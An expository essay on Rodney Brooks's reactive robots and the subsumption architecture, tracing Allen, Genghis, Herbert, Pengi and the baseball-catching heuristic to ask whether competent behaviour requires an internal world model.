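# Reactive robots and the claim that competent behaviour needs no internal model of the world

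## What Brooks claimed, and what he was arguing against

A reactive robot moves according to what its sensors register now or registered a moment ago, with little or no stored information. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter built similar machines around 1950. Reactive robots became a research programme in the mid-1980s, when Rodney Brooks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a few others gave up the usual way of programming a mobile robot, which was to have it build an internal description of its surroundings and use that to plan its movements. Brooks's robots moved around offices where people were walking, without any such central description. He concluded that a robot can use the world itself in place of a model of it, and summed this up in the slogan "The world is its own best model."

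Brooks's slogan bears on the broader question of whether anything that acts competently must have a model of its world. Theorists have offered proofs that it must, one in 1970 for devices that regulate something and another in 2025 for agents that can pursue many goals. Brooks's robots look like counterexamples. Whether they are depends on what the robots contained and what Brooks meant by a model. He was more careful on both points than his slogan suggests.

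### Sense, model, plan, act

The design Brooks opposed works in four steps. Sensors take readings, a program turns the readings into a description of what is where, a planner searches that description for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and the robot carries out the sequence. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) calls this the sense-model-plan-act framework and traces it to the Stanford Cart, Hilare in Toulouse, and Shakey at SRI, a research institute in California. Brooks objected that once the model existed, the planner could work entirely within it, without reference to the actual world.

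Shakey, a project of the late 1960s and early 1970s, is the clearest case. Someone typed a goal, such as a new position for a block, on a teletype. The robot's main sensor was a black and white television camera. A computer elsewhere in the building analysed the pictures and used them to update a set of sentences in formal logic that described the rooms and the objects in them. A planning program called STRIPS then searched for a series of actions that would achieve the goal according to those sentences. Other programs broke each action into small movements, which the robot checked using a bump bar and a count of its wheel turns.

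All this worked, and people at the time thought it a great success, but it depended a good deal on the rooms. They were bare apart from large blocks and wedges, and the builders had painted each face of a block a different colour so that the edges showed up in the camera's picture. Dark rubber baseboards marked where the pale floor met the evenly lit walls. This made it easy for the camera to find the corners of the room, which the robot used to correct its estimate of its own position. There were few blocks, so one rarely hid another. The experimenters did introduce some change by having a "gremlin" secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Shakey did not perceive the move as it happened, and could detect later that the world no longer matched its model only if the difference mattered to what it was then doing.

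The Cart had no painted blocks to help it, and modelling its surroundings was slow. It rolled one metre, stopped, took pictures, and computed from them the three-dimensional positions of nearby objects and how far it had moved. Then it planned a path around the objects, followed a little of it, and stopped again. In his thesis on the Cart, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, Moravec (1980) complained of the program's "excruciating slowness". Each stop took 10 to 15 minutes on a lightly loaded KL-10, a large computer of the period, so the Cart covered 3 to 5 metres an hour. Indoors it completed several 20-metre courses, each in about five hours and with three or four swerves around obstacles. Outdoors it passed two obstacles and hit the third, which Moravec's abstract attributes largely to harsh light and to shadows that moved while the Cart crept along.

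Researchers were still using the framework when Brooks attacked it, as the Hilare project shows. Georges Giralt's group in Toulouse started the project in 1977, and Giralt, Sobek and Chatila (1979) first described it in *A Multi-level Planning and Navigation System for a Mobile Robot*. Like the other two robots, Hilare sensed its surroundings, built a geometric model of them, and planned a path through the model. Chatila and Giralt (1987), in *Task and Path Planning for Mobile Robots*, held that autonomous mobile robots need to perceive and model their environment at several levels. The project was still running when Giralt (1990) looked back on it in *Robots et intelligence des machines*.

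These robots were slow even though they used the most powerful computers available, which did not have to fit on board. According to Brooks, most of the processing time went into perception and building the model, and rather little into planning or acting, so a cleverer planner would hardly have helped. The slowness also explains why the robots needed still surroundings. A plan made inside a model is good only as long as the model matches the world, and if a quarter of an hour passes between the picture and the movement, anything that walks past can spoil the plan. The researchers assumed, at least tacitly, that they would master static surroundings first and then go on to changing ones, but nobody ever extended any of the three robots in that way.

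On its own, the Cart's slowness is evidence only about extracting models from camera images on the hardware of 1980. Someone who believed in models could wait for faster computers and better vision programs. Brooks considered that reply and rejected it, arguing that biological vision does not seem to work by building complete models either. His rejection was a forecast that the Cart's performance could not settle.

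He had a better case in the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA in the early 1980s. The first task was to follow a paved road in daylight. The initial programs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and used it to plan steering and speed. By Brooks's account, they sometimes produced "ludicrously wrong results". Under pressure to show a working vehicle, two teams, one at the company Martin Marietta and one at Carnegie Mellon University, dropped the three-dimensional model. Their new programs identified the road in the image and steered to stay on it, and both vehicles drove successfully. Because only the method changed and the task stayed the same, this comparison is much fairer than one between different robots in different rooms. However, the task suits the simpler method, because nearly everything a driver needs to stay on a road is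 in view.

### Policy, state and model

Much of the argument about Brooks's robots has been about what words mean, so an everyday example will help define a few terms. In an old house, water might take five seconds to get from the shower tap to the shower head.

A policy is the rule that gives an agent's action for each situation or history. "If the water feels cold, turn towards hot; if it feels hot, turn back" is a purely reactive policy, since it uses only the current temperature. It works badly in this house because the bather keeps turning the tap during the delay and gets scalded. A better policy is to turn the tap a little, count to five and then feel the water again. The running count is an example of internal state, or memory, which is anything a controller stores from one moment to the next, whether or not it describes the plumbing or anything else.

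A world model is information that can be used to predict the result of a given action in a given situation. For the shower, it would include the knowledge that a quarter turn from fully cold gives lukewarm water five seconds later. A bather who knows the result of every tap position can set the tap once and step in.

Such a model can be explicit or implicit. An explicit model is a separate part that the controller consults, like a card on the tiles that lists tap positions and temperatures, which the bather reads before touching the tap. An implicit model can be recovered only by analysing the controller's behaviour or internal workings. For example, someone who has lived in the house for twenty years may turn the tap straight to the right position without a card and without being able to say what the position is. An observer who recorded the tap position for every temperature the bather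 wanted could write the card from those records.

The boundary between having a model and not having one is not always clear. The bather who counts to five uses a number that happens to fit the pipe, and the bather's behaviour in this one shower does not settle whether that is a habit or a partial, implicit model. Shakey clearly had an explicit model, because its planner read logical sentences stored in memory.

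### Four claims of different strength

Brooks published on planning and symbolic reasoning in the early 1980s, before he turned against that approach. Jordanous (2020) points this out in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares its main title with Brooks's best-known paper. In a 1997 interview, Brooks recalled that insects changed his mind. An insect flies and navigates with about a hundred thousand neurons, and he could not believe that it was doing the complicated symbolic mathematics he had been working on.

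The best-known paper is Brooks's own *Intelligence without Representation*, which he completed in 1987 and published in 1991. It concludes that in very simple intelligence, explicit representations and models of the world get in the way, and that it is better to use the world as its own model. Brooks had built robots that supported this conclusion. The paper also offers a more ambitious hypothesis, that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building "the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems". This was untested, since nobody had built most of an intelligent system by any method.

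"Unit of abstraction" refers to how one divides a system into parts. Shakey is divided at the points where one part passes a description to the next, so vision delivers a model and the planner delivers a plan. Brooks wanted each part to be a complete activity instead, such as avoiding obstacles, with its own connection from sensors to motors. One can accept this way of dividing a robot and still think that some of the parts contain models.

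He did not make the reading easy. As Jordanous observes, he never defined "representation" in the paper, and readers have drawn at least four claims from it:

1. A competent robot needs no central symbolic model, that is, no single store of facts about objects on which the rest of the program relies.
2. It needs no model of any kind, whether complete or partial, explicit or implicit.
3. It needs no internal state, so that its current sensor readings alone settle what it does.
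4. All intelligence, human intelligence included, can be built in the new way.

The list runs from mild claims to bold ones, though not quite along one scale. A controller without any memory might still have an implicit model in its fixed wiring, and the claim about all intelligence concerns how widely the method applies, regardless of what the method permits.

Brooks held without reservation that a robot needs no central symbolic model. He objected that symbolic descriptions leave out the hard part. For example, a program of the time might store the facts that a person can sit on a chair and stand on it. But most of the problem is getting from a camera image to the word "chair", and the researcher has already solved that by hand. This leaves "little for the AI programs to do but search," as Brooks put it in a sentence reproduced in the published version of Jordanous's article.

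Brooks accepted some kinds of internal model. When critics charged him with holding that a robot needs no model of any kind, he called the criticism "invalid" in *Intelligence Without Reason*. He rejected the traditional schemes of representation, but wrote that there could be "representations which are partial models of the world". Toto, a robot from his laboratory, built a map of its surroundings and used it to find its way. Brooks also wrote that systems of his type can predict what will happen and have expectations. Under the definition above, information that supports predictions about the results of actions is a world model, so by 1991 Brooks had accepted world models, provided that they were spread through the network, used no symbols, and were not data structures that a program could take out and manipulate. His best-known statement against models is also restricted, since he called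 only "complete representations of the external environment" impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action.

Brooks also allowed his robots internal state. He wrote that a system of his design "is not at all constrained to be purely reactive". Its components were finite state machines, simple devices with a few possible states that change when a message arrives or a timer runs out, so the components themselves had memory. Allen, the first robot he built this way, already had a layer that chose a distant place and headed for it. The earlier paper contains stronger-sounding lines, such as "to a large extent the state of the world determines the action" of the robot, but "to a large extent" leaves room for other influences.

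His position on goals is less clear. He rejected explicit representations of goals in the machine, by which he meant goals laid out as items for some process to select from. Yet he also said his systems could have goals. The two statements are compatible if a robot can have a goal in the sense that its activity reliably leads somewhere, or that some part of its network is active, without any symbol that stands for the destination. *Intelligence Without Reason* does not really explain how much an active element that marks a destination differs from a representation of that destination.

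Brooks did believe his claim applied to all intelligence. Some colleagues suspected that he had deliberately overstated his case to move opinion part of the way towards his view, and that he privately knew a robot would need a hybrid design, with a planner on top of a reactive controller. "That is not what I believe," he replied. He said the new approach could "cover the whole story", including human intelligence, and that thought and consciousness would emerge without anyone programming them in. He thought hybrids improved performance only a little and extended the limits of the reasoning part somewhat. He had been milder a year earlier in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), where he called the traditional approach and his own "somewhat complementary" and thought it worth asking whether a combination would be more powerful. Even in 1991 he described the matter as an empirical question and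 admitted that nobody could yet say whether his method, or the traditional one, would scale to arbitrarily complex systems.

Brooks combined the mildest claim about what is inside a robot with the boldest claim about how far the method extends. His robots are evidence about the first claim, but for the second he relied a good deal on an argument from evolutionary time. Evolution spent some 3.5 billion years on what he called the essence of "being and reacting", while people have had writing for only about 5,000. He concluded that perception and movement must be the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning should come fairly easily once they are in place.

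How long evolution took to produce an ability is poor evidence of how hard that ability is to engineer. For most of those billions of years all life was single-celled, and much of the time went into developing the chemistry of cells, which a robot builder doesn't need to reproduce. Evolution also works by generating variants and testing them, which Brooks wrote is in "stark contrast" to the way people must build intelligent systems. Perception may well be the hard part, but a robot taking five hours to travel twenty metres is better evidence of that than the fossil record. Even so, the difficulty of perception does not show that it works without models, or that reasoning could.

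## How the subsumption architecture works

If each part of a robot is a complete activity with its own connection from sensors to motors, two parts can send the motors conflicting commands at the same time. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) introduced the subsumption architecture, which settles such conflicts. The builder first gets the robot working with a single layer, which produces one activity such as avoiding obstacles. The builder then adds a second layer that can override parts of the first, and later a third. The older layers keep running and control the robot whenever the newer ones send no commands.

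### Machines, wires and messages

Each layer is a small network of finite state machines. A turnstile, for example, is a finite state machine with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. Brooks added a few registers that each hold one value, and timers that can trigger a change of state just as messages do. In some states, a machine does a small calculation on its registers and stores the result or sends it to another machine.

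Messages travel between machines along fixed wires. The machines share no memory and cannot read each other's registers. In Brooks's walking robot, messages were only 8 bits long, enough for a number from 0 to 255. A new message overwrites the previous one in the receiving register, even if the receiving machine has not yet used it, and the receiver sends no acknowledgement. Messages therefore often get lost, but this does little harm because a sender may well produce ten messages for each one the receiver examines, as Brooks noted in *Intelligence Without Reason*.

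A newer layer affects an older one through extra wires, which connect to it in one of two ways:

- **Suppression** acts on a machine's input. A message on the new wire replaces the usual message and blocks further ones from the usual source for a set time. The receiving machine treats the replacement exactly as it would treat the original.
- **Inhibition** acts on a machine's output. A message on the new wire blocks the output for a set time and puts nothing in its place.

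In the 1986 design, a single message could take over a wire for a long period that the builder had fixed in advance. In *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, Brooks (1989) shortened this period to two ticks of a clock that ticked every 0.04 seconds, so a newer layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the older layer regained control of the motors in less than a tenth of a second. If a newer layer broke down and went silent, the robot could therefore do less but still worked. The rule did not protect against a newer layer that kept sending bad commands.

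These parts make a model like Shakey's impractical. The wiring is fixed, so the program cannot create new records as it discovers new objects, and Brooks wrote that data structures that a program can rearrange are very hard to build this way. But he also pointed out that the design can in principle compute anything an ordinary computer can, so whether a particular robot contains a world model depends on its wiring. The ban on shared data later became less strict. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) describes a new programming language for Brooks's robots that let machines in the same activity share registers.

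### Allen's three layers

Allen was about 43 centimetres across and 76 centimetres tall. It had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing an echo. Like Shakey and the Cart, Allen depended on an off-board computer. Allen's computer simulated the network of machines and sent commands by radio.

The avoid layer starts with a machine that discards invalid sonar readings and arranges the rest by direction and distance. If anything is directly ahead, a machine called Collide sends a halt message to the machine that drives the robot forward. It sends this message even when the robot is standing still, though it then has no effect. Another machine, Feelforce, treats every echo as a force that pushes the robot away, and adds up the forces. If the total is large enough, a machine called Runaway sends a command to turn in the direction of the push and move off.

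With only this layer running, Allen moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something came near. Two people together could herd it through doors or between rows of disk drives. Over several hours it hit no fixed or moving obstacles, though Brooks added that the moving ones were deliberately slow.

The wander layer picks a new heading every ten seconds or so. A machine in this layer called Avoid treats the heading as a pull and adds it to the push that Feelforce computes. Avoid cycles through four states, in which it waits for both a push and a heading, adds them, checks whether the resulting movement would last long enough to be worth making, and sends the command. This command suppresses Runaway's at the input of the machine that turns the robot. Collide works as before and can still stop the robot.

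The push from an obstacle falls with the square of its distance. In illustrative units, an obstacle 1 metre away pushes with a force of 1, and one 2 metres away with a force of 0.25. Suppose the nearer obstacle is straight ahead, the farther one is directly to the left, and the wander layer pulls forward with a force of 1.5. The net force is then 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 forwards and 0.25 to the right, so the robot heads about 27 degrees to the right of straight ahead (the angle whose tangent is 0.25/0.5). Without the wander layer, the same obstacles would send it almost straight backwards.

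Brooks could have chosen a force law other than the square of the distance. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985), an earlier version of the work, used the fifth power. With that law, the obstacle on the left would push with only about 0.03, and the robot would turn less than 4 degrees. Brooks reported in 1986 that fleeing and halting together worked with a wide range of force laws and with roughly calibrated sonars. The numbers do not have to be accurate, because the robot soon takes new readings and adds up the forces again, and the halt reflex catches some of the mistakes in between.

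The explore layer sends the robot to distant places. When Allen has been idle for a few seconds, a machine called Whenlook inhibits wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. Brooks meant to use cameras for this, but the version he tested used sonar and usually picked the most distant point in the room. The search produces a goal, which is an angle to turn and a distance to travel. A machine called Pathplan then sends headings to Avoid, where they suppress the wander layer's headings.

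Avoid still bends each heading around obstacles, so the robot does not follow the line Pathplan set. The explore layer corrects for this by tracking the robot's actual path. A machine called Integrate adds up the robot's turns and movements, using counts of wheel rotation. Pathplan compares this running total with the goal and sends new headings until the two are close. It then stops sending headings, and the robot returns to wandering.

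When people walked in front of Allen, it made a detour and still reached the place it had picked, even if it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles. Sonar errors sometimes produced a goal on the far side of a wall. Then the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, Avoid sent no command, and the robot stopped. Whenlook started a new search, as it did whenever the robot was idle, and this got the robot moving again without any machine having to identify why it was stuck.

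The running total is internal state, so even Brooks's first robot had some memory. The current sonar readings could not replace the total, since they do not show how far the robot has come from its starting point. It is less clear whether the total belongs to a world model. Integrate stores nothing about the room, and no machine predicts what the robot will meet on the way. However, Pathplan's calculation works only because turning through a given angle and rolling a given distance takes the robot to a particular place. The program therefore contains a little information about the results of the robot's own actions, though this information is imperfect because it makes no allowance for slipping wheels.

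Brooks intended to go beyond Allen's layers, which correspond to the lowest three of eight levels he listed in 1986. A robot at the fourth level would build a map and use it to plan routes, and one at the eighth would reason about how objects behave and change its plans accordingly. Brooks wrote that making maps was "of crucial importance" for a robot meant to do useful work among people.

Brooks later claimed that Allen did better than the Cart at comparable tasks with much less computation, even allowing for the different sensors. It is hard to know how much to allow, because sonar measures distance directly, while the Cart spent many minutes at each stop working out distances from pictures. Two toy cars named Tom and Jerry are better evidence of how little computation the layers themselves need. Brooks described them as able to avoid obstacles, wander, and follow moving things. Every message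 in their network was a single bit, and the whole three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

### Debugging each layer in the real world

Brooks's rule for adding layers was to debug each one thoroughly and then never alter it. One reason for such a rule is that newer layers use values from inside older ones. The wander layer, for example, uses the force that the avoid layer computes, so a change to the avoid layer could disrupt every layer above it.

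Brooks also wanted to test each layer in real conditions before building on it. According to Brooks, his laboratory tested robots from the first day in the most complex surroundings they were meant for, which for most of them were offices where people unconnected with the research walked about freely. A bottom layer that works only in an empty room can thus fail before other layers depend on it.

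Brooks said that debugging had not been especially difficult, because anyone could see at a glance how the robot was dealing with its surroundings. Watching the robot shows that something has gone wrong, but it is less helpful for finding the cause. Brooks wrote a year later that it is often hard to say which behaviour produced a particular series of actions.

Brooks did not follow the rule against altering layers while he was still working out a design, as the two versions of his paper on Allen show. When he wrote the 1985 version, he had tested the layers only on a simulated robot. The simulation was fairly demanding, with errors of up to 5 per cent in every turn and movement and sonar echoes that could bounce off several walls. In that design, the explore layer took control by blocking the lower layers for two seconds, during which the robot could not avoid anything coming towards it.

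By 1986 the program was running on the physical robot, and Brooks had removed this weakness. Whenlook inhibited only wandering, so Allen could still retreat if someone approached during the search, and Integrate recorded how far the robot had moved. In the bottom layer, Brooks had also changed the force law and split the machine that drove the motors into one for turning and one for moving forward. He did not say whether trials on the real robot had prompted these changes.

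### How Genghis walked

Allen had one motor for driving and one for steering. Genghis, a six-legged robot 35 centimetres long and weighing about a kilogram, had twelve motors. One motor on each leg swung it forwards and backwards, and another raised and lowered it. Four small onboard processors ran the whole program, with about 1 kilobyte of working memory and 10 kilobytes of permanent memory between them.

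Brooks built the control network in eight stages, each of which left a robot that worked. The finished network had 57 finite state machines.

| What the new machines do | Machines added | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hold each leg in a set position, so that the robot stands | 12 | 12 |
| Lift, swing and lower the legs, so that it walks | 20 | 32 |
| Raise a leg slightly when it presses too hard on the ground | 12 | 44 |
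| Lift a leg higher on the next step if it met resistance | 6 | 50 |
| Lift a front leg higher after a whisker touches something | 2 | 52 |
| Block the response to pressure when the body tilts steeply | 2 | 54 |
| Allow walking only when something warm moves nearby | 2 | 56 |
| Steer towards the movement | 1 | 57 |

A step begins when one of a leg's machines receives a trigger message and lifts the leg. Another machine responds to the raised position by swinging the leg forward, and a third then lowers it to the ground. Meanwhile, a single machine for the whole robot adds up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative. It repeatedly sends every leg the same small correction to bring the sum back to zero. The raised leg does not respond, because its own command to swing forward suppresses the correction. The legs on the ground move backward, which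 pushes the body forward. If three legs each swing forward 20 degrees, for instance, the three on the ground each move back 20 degrees.

One further machine sets the order in which the legs move by sending out the triggers at fixed times. Brooks made two versions. One lifts three legs together, then the other three 1.2 seconds later, a pattern called the alternating tripod. The other lifts one leg every 0.4 seconds, working from back to front. A full cycle takes 2.4 seconds in both. Changing the gait requires replacing only this machine.

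The 32 machines that produce this walk use no sensors apart from the position control built into each motor. They add up the most recently commanded swing angles, which they keep in registers, and a timer sets the rhythm. At this stage Genghis therefore walked on internal state alone, which made it almost the opposite of a reactive robot. It could get over obstacles, but it pitched and rolled a good deal while doing so.

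Brooks concluded that robust walking is possible with very limited central coordination, and he offered the robot as an existence proof in a debate about how insects walk. The proof is incomplete because the robot still timed its legs centrally. But in stick insects, Schmitz, Dean and colleagues report in *A Biologically Inspired Controller for Hexapod Walking*, neither the movement of a single leg nor the coordination of all six appears to follow a central program.

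Brooks began using sensors when he wanted the robot to walk more steadily on rough ground. A leg that comes down on an obstacle has to tilt the body to reach its set position, and this increases the load on its motor. The new machines measured this load and raised the leg a little when the load was too high. Brooks had the robot walk over an obstacle 5 centimetres high and recorded its tilt for 12 seconds. The new machines reduced the variation in pitch (tilting forwards and backwards) by about 35 per cent and in roll (tilting sideways) by about 28 per cent.

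They also caused a new problem. When the body pitched steeply, most of the weight fell on the front or the rear legs, and the machines responded by raising those legs, so the robot sagged and pitched even more. Following the rule against altering older layers, Brooks left the faulty response in place and added two machines that inhibited it whenever the tilt sensor showed a steep pitch. A designer who could change the original machines might have corrected their response directly. With the added machines, the total reduction in pitch variation rose to about 47 per cent, while roll hardly changed. These figures come from one kind of obstacle, and Brooks did not say how many runs he made, but the effect on pitch is large.

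The top layers made Genghis follow people. Infrared sensors at the front detected a person moving, and the robot walked only for a short time after each detection. A single steering machine shortened the backward swing of the legs on the side of the movement, so the robot turned that way and could follow someone walking slowly. The leg machines received only a new swing limit, and no message in the network referred to a person or to following.

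Brooks stressed that Genghis had no central record of its position and posture, which a conventional controller might have used to work out what each leg should do. It also had no geometric model of its own body, and no single place where information about even one leg came together. Brooks believed that this was why the robot coped well with rough ground, but he did not compare it with a centrally controlled robot of the same build.

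Genghis's successor, Attila, was a test of whether the method could handle more hardware. Each leg could move in three directions instead of two, and Brooks counted 23 actuators and over 150 sensors, compared with 12 and 20 on Genghis. Many of the sensor readings were used to estimate how the body was moving, whereas an older design would have fed them into a geometric model. Brooks admitted that Attila was still far less complex than an insect.

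### Learning when to step

Brooks had designed every connection in Genghis's network by hand. He and his colleague Pattie Maes then tried to have a six-legged robot learn to coordinate its legs. Each leg already had its own behaviours, and Maes and Brooks gave each behaviour a simple learning rule. The rule tracked correlations among which other behaviours were active, whether the behaviour itself was active, and whether a switch on the robot's belly was sending negative feedback. Each behaviour used these correlations to learn when it should run.

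At first the legs flailed chaotically. Brooks reported that after about 20 trials per leg, over a minute or two in total, the robot reliably walked with the alternating tripod gait. Nobody had programmed the order of the steps, and no central process did the learning. This partly closes the gap that the fixed timing had left in his argument about insects.

The robot's fast learning is less surprising given how much was built in. Maes and Brooks supplied the leg behaviours, the learning rule and the feedback signal, so the robot had to learn only when to run each behaviour. Many trained walking controllers must also learn how to move the legs, which makes the problem much larger. *Intelligence Without Reason* lists learning entirely new behaviours as a separate goal, and Brooks wrote there that his laboratory had tried and failed to reach it through simulated evolution.

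What the robot learned is closer to a world model than anything in the hand-built network that made Genghis walk. Each behaviour stored how its own activity in a given situation correlated with bad feedback, which is information about the likely result of an action. But this information covered only one behaviour and one signal, and the robot used it only to decide whether that behaviour should run.

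The method may also have depended on the robot having six legs. Taylor, in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, tried it on a simulated four-legged robot, which could not learn to coordinate its legs so that it never fell over. A six-legged robot can lift three legs and still stand on the other three. A four-legged robot is down to three feet when it lifts one leg, and it falls if its weight is outside the triangle they form. Far fewer combinations of leg movements are therefore safe, and more trials end in a fall.

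## How sensing takes the place of stored knowledge

Genghis could at first walk using only stored values, with almost no sensing. Herbert, another robot from Brooks's laboratory, relied almost entirely on sensing, and its program kept no information for longer than three seconds. It wandered through offices, took soda cans from desks and carried them back to where it had started. Brooks wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that the world, unlike a stored description, is "always exactly up to date", and that a robot has to sense it appropriately and often enough.

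Most of what a robot can sense at any moment is irrelevant to its next movement, so for the robot to act appropriately, its builder has to find a sensor reading that determines what it should do next. Herbert's builders looked for such readings in the effects of the robot's own actions.

### Herbert and the soda can

Jon Connell, who programmed Herbert, describes the robot in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989). Herbert had more than 40 behaviours, spread across 24 small processors. Once a second, a laser scanner measured the distance to objects up to about 12 feet (3.7 metres) in front of the robot. Thirty infrared sensors detected nearby obstacles, and a compass gave the robot's heading. No behaviour could send a message to another. Each one read its sensors and issued commands, and a network with fixed priorities determined which commands reached the motors.

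The behaviours had to run in the right order, and they coordinated by sensing the robot's surroundings and its own body. The can-finding behaviour drove the robot until its arm was lined up with a can. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheel counters and started the arm when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the can-finding behaviour. Sensors on the arm located the can, and the arm lowered the hand so that there was a finger on either side. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed, and once it had closed, the arm pulled back.

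Herbert's behaviours did not have to run in a fixed order, so a person could hand the robot a can. The can broke the beam, the hand closed and the arm pulled back, just as if the robot had found the can itself. A program that stepped through a stored plan would need an extra branch to handle this. According to Brooks, the design also let the arm cope with many different cluttered desktops.

The drawback is that a signal sensed from the world can be ambiguous. Herbert's arm could detect that the wheels had stopped, but not why. If the robot had stopped for some reason other than finding a can, the arm could have started searching for one that was not there. This error does little harm in a robot that collects litter, but it could do more in a robot holding a kettle.

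To get home, Herbert used rules about doors, such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". It had one set of rules for the way out and another for the way back. It used the gap between its fingers to tell whether it was holding a can, and followed the return rules if it was and the outbound rules if not. Connell had chosen the two sets so that the robot would retrace its path fairly reliably.

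The gap between the fingers serves as memory, since the hand preserves it for the whole journey home. Connell's three-second limit applied only to the electronics. The gap has an advantage over a stored note that a can has been found. If someone took the can away, the gap would change at once and the outbound rules would apply again, while a robot with a stored note would continue home with an empty hand until something corrected the note.

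The rules also depended on the building's layout. Herbert could not have told apart two southbound doors that required different turns, a problem roboticists call perceptual aliasing.

Herbert's test record is better for the parts of its job than for the whole job. Brooks reported that it found cans with its laser in some tens of trials, picked up cans over 100 times, and navigated reliably for many hours. It did the entire job, from setting out to returning with a can, once. Brooks blamed the hardware, because chips worked loose in their sockets and the average time between such failures was no more than 15 minutes. If the failures came at random at that rate, at most about 37 per cent of 15-minute runs and 14 per cent of half-hour runs would have finished without one.

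The robot's poor sockets reasonably explain the lack of further complete runs. Its single success shows that a robot with no long-term electronic memory can complete a task with several stages, but without more runs we can't tell how often it would have done so with better sockets.

Brooks's second lesson was that purposeful behaviour is weak evidence of an explicit internal model. Herbert appeared to plan paths and build maps but did neither, so an observer who inferred a map from the way it returned home would have been wrong.

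### The bee that is chasing me

Herbert could treat every can the same way, but many tasks involve several similar objects that need different treatment at different moments. Programs usually handle such objects by naming each one and keeping a record of it. Philip Agre and David Chapman looked for a way to avoid keeping these records. In *Pengi* (1987), they accepted that people often make and follow plans, but argued that beneath any planning, people continually decide what to do now. Their program, Pengi, played a video game called Pengo on that principle.

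Spector's *Situated Activity* describes Pengo, a game in which the player steers a penguin around a maze of ice blocks. Bees chase the penguin and kill it if they get close. The penguin and the bees can kick a block to make it slide, and a sliding block kills whatever it hits. A good move may therefore involve a particular bee, a particular block and the line between them.

With 5 bees and 20 blocks, a program that names every object must track 100 pairs of bee and block, all of which change as the bees move. Pengi referred to objects by their role in what the penguin was doing, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I am about to kick". Agre and Chapman called this deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words like "here" and "that one", which refer to different things depending on who uses them and where. To kick a block at the bee chasing it, Pengi needed to check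 one relation, whether the block was in line with that bee.

The program's visual system could place a marker on an object, such as an approaching bee, and then test simple facts about it, such as how near it was or whether a block stood in the way. A fixed circuit of logic gates used the results to select the next move. When one bee died and another took up the chase, the marker moved to the new bee, and the same gates handled it without any new record. The markers were a small amount of internal state, since they stayed on their objects from one moment to the next.

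Agre and Chapman described the result as complex and apparently planful activity without explicit models of the world, but conceded that Pengi played badly. A more serious limitation is that they simulated the visual system, so the program received bees and blocks already separated from the background. This is open to the same objection Brooks made to giving a program the word "chair".

Brooks's laboratory provided some evidence that the idea works with real camera images. He described a program that followed moving objects by combining two unreliable visual routines. One tracked a single blob in the image and often lost it. The other detected motion and gave many false signals, especially when the robot itself was moving. The program switched to whichever routine was still working and steered to keep the blob at a fixed place in the image. By his account, the robot reliably followed a black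 trash can dragged on a string, a blue toy car on a blue floor, and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. Nothing in the program stood for a trash can or a notebook, only for the thing it was following.

Matthew Ginsberg criticised Pengi's approach, arguing that any scheme that fixes a response to every situation in advance must become impossibly large. With 40 yes-or-no readings there are about a trillion situations, and each further reading doubles the number. David Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the argument applies to arbitrary tables of responses, whereas real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. He supported this with a second program, built like Pengi, that solved a block-stacking puzzle Ginsberg had posed. His reply works for tasks in which a few roles cover most of what matters, but it does not show that every task is like that, and Ginsberg's objection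 still holds for the rest.

The other criticism was that Pengi still relied on representation. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) argued that programs of this kind are entirely symbolic. They counted a signal that stands for the bee chasing the penguin as a symbol, even if it stands for different bees at different times. This seems right, but a symbol need not belong to a world model. The signal carries information about where a bee is now, which is not enough by itself to work out what a kick would do.

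### Catching a ball without predicting where it lands

A robot that steers to keep a blob in one place in its image is controlling what it sees, so it doesn't need to work out where the object is going. The same approach can solve a problem that seems to require prediction. A baseball fielder has to reach the place where a high ball will come down, several seconds before it gets there. *Catching a Baseball* (1968), by the physicist Seville Chapman, points out that the fielder has an easier option than estimating the ball's speed and direction and calculating its path.

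Take a ball that travels straight towards a fielder with no air resistance, and suppose that the fielder is already standing where it will land. Let the ball's horizontal speed be v, its total flight time T, and the acceleration due to gravity g. For simplicity, let the ball start and finish at the height of the fielder's eyes. After a time t, it still has to travel for a time T − t, so its horizontal distance from the fielder is

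v(T − t).

Its height is the usual ut − ½gt², where u is the upward speed at launch. The height has to be zero again at time T, which makes u equal to ½gT. Substituting this gives a height of

½gt(T − t).

The tangent of the ball's elevation angle is its height divided by its horizontal distance. The factor T − t cancels, and

tan θ = gt/(2v).

Since g and v are constant, the tangent grows at a constant rate. In this sense, the fielder sees the ball climb steadily until the catch, even while it is falling.

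The rate changes for an observer anywhere else. The table gives the tangent for a ball that travels horizontally at 20 metres per second and lands 80 metres away after 4 seconds.

| Time after launch | Fielder on the landing spot | 10 metres too far back | 10 metres too far forward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 second | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.294 |
| 2 seconds | 0.490 | 0.392 | 0.653 |
| 3 seconds | 0.735 | 0.490 | 1.470 |

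If the growth slows down, the fielder is too far back and the ball will drop in front, so the fielder needs to run forward. If the growth speeds up, the fielder is too far forward and the ball will pass overhead, so the fielder needs to run backward.

A fielder who runs at the right speed sees the tangent grow at a constant rate, just as one who is already in place does. Someone who starts 10 metres too far back and runs forward at 2.5 metres per second arrives exactly with the ball. The horizontal distance between fielder and ball shrinks at 22.5 metres per second throughout, so the tangent grows by 0.218 each second. The fielder therefore only has to adjust their speed to keep the tangent growing at a constant rate, without knowing v, g, T or the landing place. This takes only enough memory to compare the present rate with the rate a moment ago.

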